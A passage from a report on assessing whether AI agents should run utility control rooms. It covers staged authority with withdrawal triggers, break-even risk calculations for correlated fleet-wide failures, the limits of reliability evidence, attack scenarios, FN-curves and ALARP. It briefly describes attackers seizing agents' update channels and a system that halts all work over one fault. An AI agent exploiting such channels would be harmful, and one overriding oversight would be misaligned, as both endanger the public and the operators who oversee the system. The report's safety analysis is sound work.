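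The system also stopped far more than it needed to. Only one flight plan had caused an error, but the software stopped processing all of them. The review panel thought the design should have protected against this better, for example by setting that plan aside. NATS argued that the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that stopping was safest because it triggered an alarm and let an engineer investigate. The supplier's reason was that losing one message could corrupt later updates to the same plan.

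These arguments have some force, but designers could address them by having the system set aside the first plan that caused an error, along with any later updates to it, and stop if several more plans caused errors within a few minutes. The backup could also have rejected the plan that had just stopped the main system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have prevented that plan from being passed to the backup. Neither change would have required a second program.

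Restarting needs the same care, so an agent that stops because of a particular message should not receive that message again when it restarts. In the NATS failure, the flight plan that had caused the error stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and stopped. NATS staff didn't contact the supplier for more than four hours, and the supplier then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

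### Widening the agent's authority in stages

A company can give an agent very little authority at first and add more as the evidence improves. It should decide this separately for each function. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest full automation for balancing that has to happen within milliseconds, human approval for restoring service, and human command in a crisis. Their proposal is based on reasoning rather than a trial, but it fits the cases above. Some functions may never need an agent that does more than advise.

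The evidence and triggers below are examples for the imaginary company.

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | What should trigger withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Running unseen beside operators | Good results in a simulator, and a connection that lets data out of the control network but no commands in | Any attempt to send a command |
| Advising | Live proposals at least as good as the operators' decisions, including in difficult events | Crews accept more of the wrong advice planted in drills than the pass mark allows |
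| Acting within limits | Crews do better with the advice than without it, and the limits hold when testers attack them | More errors than the human baseline, or repeated commands that the limits block |
| Acting alone | A long record in one room and then one group, few joint failures in fleet tests, and a tested fallback for every room | The same serious error in two rooms, a failed takeover drill, or signs of an intruder |

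"Acting alone" means that nobody approves or watches each action. The independent limits and the safe states stay in place.

While the agent runs unseen, it receives live data and the company records what it would have done. This carries almost no risk but is slow. The operators in the earlier example made mistakes in 1.8% of events. To be 95% confident that the agent does better, the company needs about 165 events in a row without a mistake. If the ten rooms together have 50 such events a year, that takes more than three years. A simulator can provide more events and also show what would have happened when the agent and the operators disagreed, which live data can't.

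Expanding from one control room to several introduces a new risk, because an agent that performs well alone may not do so alongside copies of itself. Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They recommend testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. For control rooms, this means starting with one room, then expanding to one group of rooms, then adding one group at a time.

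The company should set the triggers in advance, like the pass marks for takeover drills. For ordinary errors, a trigger has to allow for chance. If the human baseline is two errors per 1,000 switching steps, an equally good agent would make six or more in 1,000 steps about 2% of the time, so six is a reasonable point at which to withdraw it and investigate. The same serious error in two rooms should be a trigger by itself, because the other eight copies probably have the same weakness.

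A new model should first run in the background, with its output hidden from operators and not used to control anything, even if its predecessor had acted alone for years. CrowdStrike's four successful releases were poor evidence that the fifth would work, because the fifth was the first to use the faulty part of the program.

An agent becomes harder to withdraw as its authority grows. If it only advises, it can be switched off within a minute while the operators carry on. If it acts alone in ten control rooms, replacing it in all of them takes 30 operators, and a company with a relief team of six will be tempted to leave an agent running even when it has doubts about it. The company should let the agent act alone only in as many rooms as it can staff at short notice, unless conventional equipment can keep the others safe until operators arrive.

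## Calculating net risk and deciding

Limits, fallbacks and gradual rollout all reduce the harm an AI agent can do, but someone still has to decide whether to use one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs fifty sites, and the human operators at each have a 0.1 chance of making a serious error in any year. Each serious error causes an outage at that site, so the company expects five site outages a year. An AI agent would cut the chance to 0.02 per site, reducing the expected number of outages to one a year. But it would also add a yearly chance, q, that all fifty sites fail together.

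### The break-even point

With the agent in charge, the expected number of site outages is 1 + 50q, which equals the human total of five when q is 0.08. If the company cared only about the number of outages, it could accept an agent that shut down all fifty sites every 13 years.

Few people would agree to that, because outages usually do more damage when they happen together. Suppose each outage does ten times the usual harm when every site is down. If an ordinary outage counts as one unit of harm, the agent's yearly total is:

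1 + (50 × 10 × q) = 1 + 500q

The break-even point is now 0.008, or one total failure in 125 years. The answer depends as much on the multiplier as on q.

| Harm per outage when all fifty sites fail | Break-even q | One total failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary outage | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| Ten times as much | 0.008 | 125 years |
| Fifty times as much | 0.0016 | 625 years |

The company can estimate the multiplier from details such as how long hospital generators last and how many sites its repair crews can reach in a day. A good fallback lowers the multiplier. If tested manual operation cut it from ten to five, the break-even q would double to 0.016.

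The human side of the calculation needs the same care. If the human baseline shows that crews would all fail together once in 500 years, this adds one unit of harm a year to the human total, and the break-even q rises to 0.01. But better displays might cut the crews' error rate from 0.1 to 0.07. The agent would then have to cause less than 3.5 units of harm a year instead of less than five, and the break-even q would fall to 0.005. A real agent could also fail at ten or thirty sites at once, so each size of failure needs its own term.

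### Why a clean record proves so little

The company would quickly learn how often ordinary outages happen under the agent. Three years at fifty sites is 150 site-years, in which human crews would be expected to have about 15 outages. If the agent had three, the company could be 95% confident that the agent's rate was below about 0.05 outages per site per year.

For total failure, the same period counts as only three years, because all the copies share the fault and running more of them doesn't provide more independent evidence about it. A supplier that advertises 5,000 site-years without a total failure across a fleet of 1,000 sites has five years of evidence.

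Statisticians use the "rule of three" for events that have not happened yet. After n years without the event, the 95% upper limit on its yearly chance is about 3/n. To rule out a yearly chance above 0.008, the company would need about 375 years without a total failure (3 ÷ 0.008). If the true chance were 0.008, a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time. After ten years without a total failure, the yearly chance could still be as high as about 0.26 by exact calculation.

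Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time T. The observer should then put the chance that it runs for a further time t at:

T ÷ (T + t)

After ten clean years, the chance of ten more is therefore 50%, and the chance of a failure in the next year is one in 11. It would take 124 clean years to bring the chance of a failure in the next year down to 0.008. This is shorter than 375 years because 0.008 is a best estimate here instead of a 95% limit, but no company can wait that long either.

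An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that should typically run for a million hours before failing. If engineers can test it for only a thousand hours, they have to believe almost the whole claim before testing starts.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to encounter the frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

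A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a long record with the old version is weaker evidence about the new one. A company that replaces its agent's model twice a year may never have more than six months of direct evidence about the model in use.

The limit on how much reliability anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. A reactor protection program of a few lines is much easier to assess than air traffic control software. People sometimes cite the 1993 paper as if it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

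### Evidence that takes less than a century

The company can estimate q faster by splitting it into parts that it can measure. Suppose an independent device blocks dangerous commands, and in five years it has stopped 12 attempts by the agents to take the same wrong action at every site. That is 2.4 near misses a year. If the device fails to block one such attempt in 100, the sites would all fail together about 0.024 times a year, three times the break-even rate.

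To get below 0.008, the device must fail no more than once in 300 attempts. By the rule of three, 900 successful tests in a row would show this, and engineers can run that many on a simple device in weeks. The company can therefore rely on two claims it can check now instead of one that would take centuries to check.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the device and the agents fail for different reasons. A false measurement that both accepted would cause both to fail at once. Near misses also reveal only faults that give a warning, and the CrowdStrike fault gave none.

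Design analysis can rule out some failures. If two groups of sites have no update channel in common, one faulty update can't reach both on the same night. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match what engineers have built.

Stress tests are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often those faults will cause failures in operation. If a bridge holds twice its expected load, engineers can be fairly sure it will hold a normal one. But software often fails on a particular combination of inputs, which need not be extreme, so an agent that gets through a simulated hurricane could still fail on a mild day with one odd reading.

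**Simulation** can provide thousands of years of experience, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that would make every site fail once every ten years. That possibility alone adds 0.01 to q (0.1 × 0.1), which is more than the break-even rate, however many simulated years the agent runs without failing.

**The supplier's record** adds a little evidence. If a development method has worked in all n earlier projects and the observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90%. Even this is probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

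Following a respected standard has a similar weakness. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of the standard still didn't agree on what following it proved.

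Conservative Bayesian inference is a careful way to combine several kinds of evidence, which is better than relying on one. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as being 90% sure that q is below 0.01, and assumes the worst about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to driverless cars and found that limited prior knowledge could support useful claims.

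*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also links this method to gradual rollout through "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits exposure at first and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. It also describes ways to reuse evidence from an earlier version of the software if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini expected combined evidence to help only slightly with the most demanding requirements. A company's limit of one total failure in 125 years (about 1.1 million hours) is much easier to meet than an aircraft maker's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

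The claim has to be precise, whatever the evidence for it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting from explicit claims, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Engineers can try to disprove the claim that "the agents will not shut down all fifty sites more than once in 125 years while their data feeds are working", but "the agent is safe" is too vague to test.

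### Adding attacks as scenarios

None of this evidence shows how often someone will attack, so the assessor should leave attacks out of q and assess them with scenarios instead. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends building credible scenarios where uncertainty makes ordinary risk estimates impossible. These range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible.

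The assessor can work out how often each scenario would have to happen to cancel the agent's benefit. Suppose the company's best estimate of q, for accidents alone, is 0.004. The agent then causes three units of harm a year (1 + 500 × 0.004), compared with five for the human crews, an advantage of two units a year.

| Attack made possible by the agent | Harm | Cancels the benefit if it happens more than once in |
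|---|---|---|
| Intruder uses one group's credentials to shut down ten sites for a few hours | 20 | 10 years |
| Intruder uses the update channel to shut down all fifty sites for a few hours | 500 | 250 years |
| Intruder shuts down all fifty sites and damages equipment, so repairs take weeks | 5,000 | 2,500 years |

The company has to compare these thresholds, which are not forecasts, with what it knows about how hard each attack would be. If specialists with AI tools took over the update channel in three days, managers would have no basis for saying that a real attacker will succeed less than once in 250 years. They could then put the fifty sites on separate channels or decide against using the agent. If the specialists failed after months of trying, the scenario would count for less in the decision, at least until the next test.

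An attack route that already existed under human crews counts against the agent only if the agent makes it reach further.

### Plotting frequency against severity

An average can't show whether harm comes from many small failures or one huge one. Engineers show this with a frequency-consequence curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so that common small accidents and rare large ones fit on the same graph.

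The fifty-site company could plot the number of sites hit instead of the number of deaths. The curve for human crews starts at five failures a year that hit at least one site, then drops almost to zero. The agent's curve starts at about one a year, then drops to q and stays there up to fifty sites. The agent has fewer failures that hit a single site but more that hit many at once. Comparing only the averages, three units for the agent and five for the crews, would hide this difference.

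HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* covers British rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001 and separates out the main-line train accidents that automatic train protection could have prevented. An FN-curve for preventable accidents like these shows the risk that automation can remove, but the company also needs a curve for the risk that automation adds.

Regulators sometimes draw a limit on the graph. HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It also set one in 10,000 as the highest yearly risk of death a member of the public should face, and one in a million or less as broadly acceptable. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that industry uses these limits widely.

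A risk can meet one of the two kinds of limit and fail the other. Suppose the company serves two million people, and a failure of all fifty sites would kill 50 customers. At the break-even q of 0.008, each customer's risk of dying this way is one in five million a year, well within the acceptable range. But the accident would happen 40 times as often as HSE's limit for 50 deaths allows. HSE warns that this limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, so a power company can use it for comparison but not as a ready-made standard.

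Limits of this kind also have a logical flaw. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates it with two systems. One has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 people once in 100 years. If the limit allows accidents that kill n or more people up to 1/n times a year, both systems only just pass.

If a regulator judges the two systems as one, it should allow twice as many accidents, so the limit on accidents that kill at least n people becomes 2/n a year. Accidents that kill at least ten people then happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, so the combined system passes easily although neither system has changed. A company could exploit this by choosing how to group its sites. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) concludes that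 decision-makers should choose the option with the least average harm. The curve is still worth drawing because it makes people look at the rare failures before they agree on an average.

### Two rules for accepting a risk

British law often requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to the 1949 case Edwards v National Coal Board. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

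This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a unit of harm in the fifty-site example is worth £1 million, and a device that limits the agent's commands would cut q from 0.004 to 0.002, preventing one unit of harm a year. If the device cost £1.5 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. HSE gives no formula for how far the cost can exceed the benefit before a measure is no longer required, but it says the margin should be larger when the risk is larger.

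For most risks, companies meet the test by following established good practice. Hardly any exists for AI agents in control rooms, so a company using one would have to follow whatever practice does apply and then consider each further measure on its merits. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that the duty lies with the company that creates the risk, and that some legal duties are absolute and must be met whatever the cost. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind its tolerability limits.

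France uses a different rule for automated road transport. The overall level of safety must be at least equal to the existing level, or to that of systems that do a comparable job. *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from STRMTG, the state body that oversees these systems, explains that the rule covers every kind of danger to passengers, staff and third parties, not only collisions and malfunctions. If no comparable system exists, the company can do a specific safety study instead. The guide leaves cyberattacks to a separate analysis.

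Because the French rule concerns the overall level, it seems to allow a new risk if reductions elsewhere outweigh it. An agent with a q of 0.004 would pass, with three units of harm against five. ALARP could still require the company to buy the device, because the company must take further reasonable steps even if it is already safer than before.

Either rule can miss harm outside its scope. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) excludes service performance, so a taxi fleet that stopped without hurting anyone might not count against the system. "At least as safe" can also be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm system that misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Whether it is safer depends on how operators respond to it.

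### Does a catastrophe deserve extra weight?

The multiplier of ten already covers the extra damage when every site fails at once. People disagree about whether a catastrophe should count for more than the damage it does.

Those who say yes point out that a region can absorb regular small losses with repair budgets, insurance and help from neighbours, but a single huge loss can exhaust all three and may have effects that nobody thought to include in the multiplier. Many people also object more strongly to a disaster when someone else chose to take the risk for them. HSE gives more weight to hazards that could cause severe harm, such as a large explosion in a built-up area, and accepts a higher value for preventing a death when people particularly fear the risk.

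One argument against extra weight is that someone who dies because of a local outage loses as much as someone who dies in a regional one. Extra weight can also increase total harm. If the company gave a total failure double weight, the break-even q would fall to 0.004. It would then reject an agent with a q of 0.006, although that agent would cut total harm, including the harm from total failures, from five units a year to four.

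People often confuse this question with uncertainty about q. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that q is 0.001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.05. The more likely figure is well below the break-even point, but the average, 0.0108, is above it, so the company should reject this agent even if it gives catastrophes no extra weight. Much of people's caution about rare disasters may come from a sound suspicion that the official estimate is too low.

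For failures that a region can recover from, the case against extra weight seems stronger, provided that the multiplier and q are estimated honestly and include what could go wrong. It is weaker for losses that would leave nobody able to recover, because later good years could not make up for them. Anyone who adds extra weight should state it as a separate number, so that others can see how many ordinary injuries or outages they are accepting in exchange. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that when nobody can prove that a system meets strict requirements, relaxing them is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

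### What it costs to wait

If the company refused the agent and kept its human crews for another ten years, it would have about 40 ordinary outages that the agent would have prevented. If it waited for 375 clean years, it would have about 1,500, and those clean years would have to come from someone else's sites.

The people hurt by these outages are easy to overlook because nobody decided to hurt them. A manager who approves an agent that later shuts down fifty sites will face an inquiry, but one who keeps an error-prone system for another decade probably won't. Littlewood and Strigini recognised in 1993 that a moderately dependable machine could reduce risk by replacing people who often fail, possibly in robotic surgery. They were more sceptical about replacing parts of a system that was already safe enough.

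Waiting does less harm if the company helps its operators in the meantime. Better displays would cut the total for human operators from 5 units to 3.5, and AI advice might reduce it further. The table compares these options. Its figures are also imaginary, and they leave out attacks and any total failures that crews cause by themselves.

| Arrangement | Ordinary outages a year | Best estimate of q | Total harm a year | Total harm if q is four times higher |
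|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, as now | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| People alone, better displays | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| People with AI advice | 2 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 4 |
| AI alone, within independent limits | 1 | 0.002 | 2 | 5 |
| AI alone, without those limits | 1 | 0.004 | 3 | 9 |

AI alone within limits does best if the estimates are right. If q is four times higher, AI alone does no better than the present crews, and better displays do best. AI advice is not the best option in either case, but it is never more than half a unit worse than the best. If the company thinks both sets of figures are equally likely, advice has the lowest average, at 3.25 units, which is a good reason to begin with it.

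### Making the decision

A small installation makes weak evidence less dangerous. If the company used the agent at ten sites, it would still avoid 0.8 outages a year. If each outage did twice the usual harm when all ten sites failed together, the worst accident would cause 20 units of harm instead of 500. The break-even q would rise from 0.008 to 0.04, or one failure of all ten sites in 25 years. The company still couldn't prove the agent meets this limit, but it would lose much less if it were wrong.

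The company should decide separately for each function. The pessimistic estimate should account for doubts about the simulator, shared causes of failure and the fallback. The company should reconsider the decision when there is a new model, a new supplier or a serious near miss.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Total harm is lower even on the pessimistic estimate, no credible attack scenario reverses the result, and the fallback has passed tests at full scale | Lets the agent act alone, keeps the independent limits and safe states, and continues the takeover drills |
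| **Approve with limits** | Total harm is lower on the pessimistic estimate only if the agent runs a few sites or has a narrow range of actions | Starts with one group of sites, and expands only when new evidence supports it |
| **Keep as adviser** | The agent clearly reduces ordinary errors, but a plausible value of q or a credible attack would cancel the benefit of letting it act | Leaves the decisions with people, limits how far one piece of bad advice can spread, and records the agent's errors |
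| **Refuse** | Better displays or conventional automation would reduce harm at least as much, or even the agent's advice could cause a failure that people can't catch in time | Improves the human system now, and looks at the agent again only if the evidence changes |
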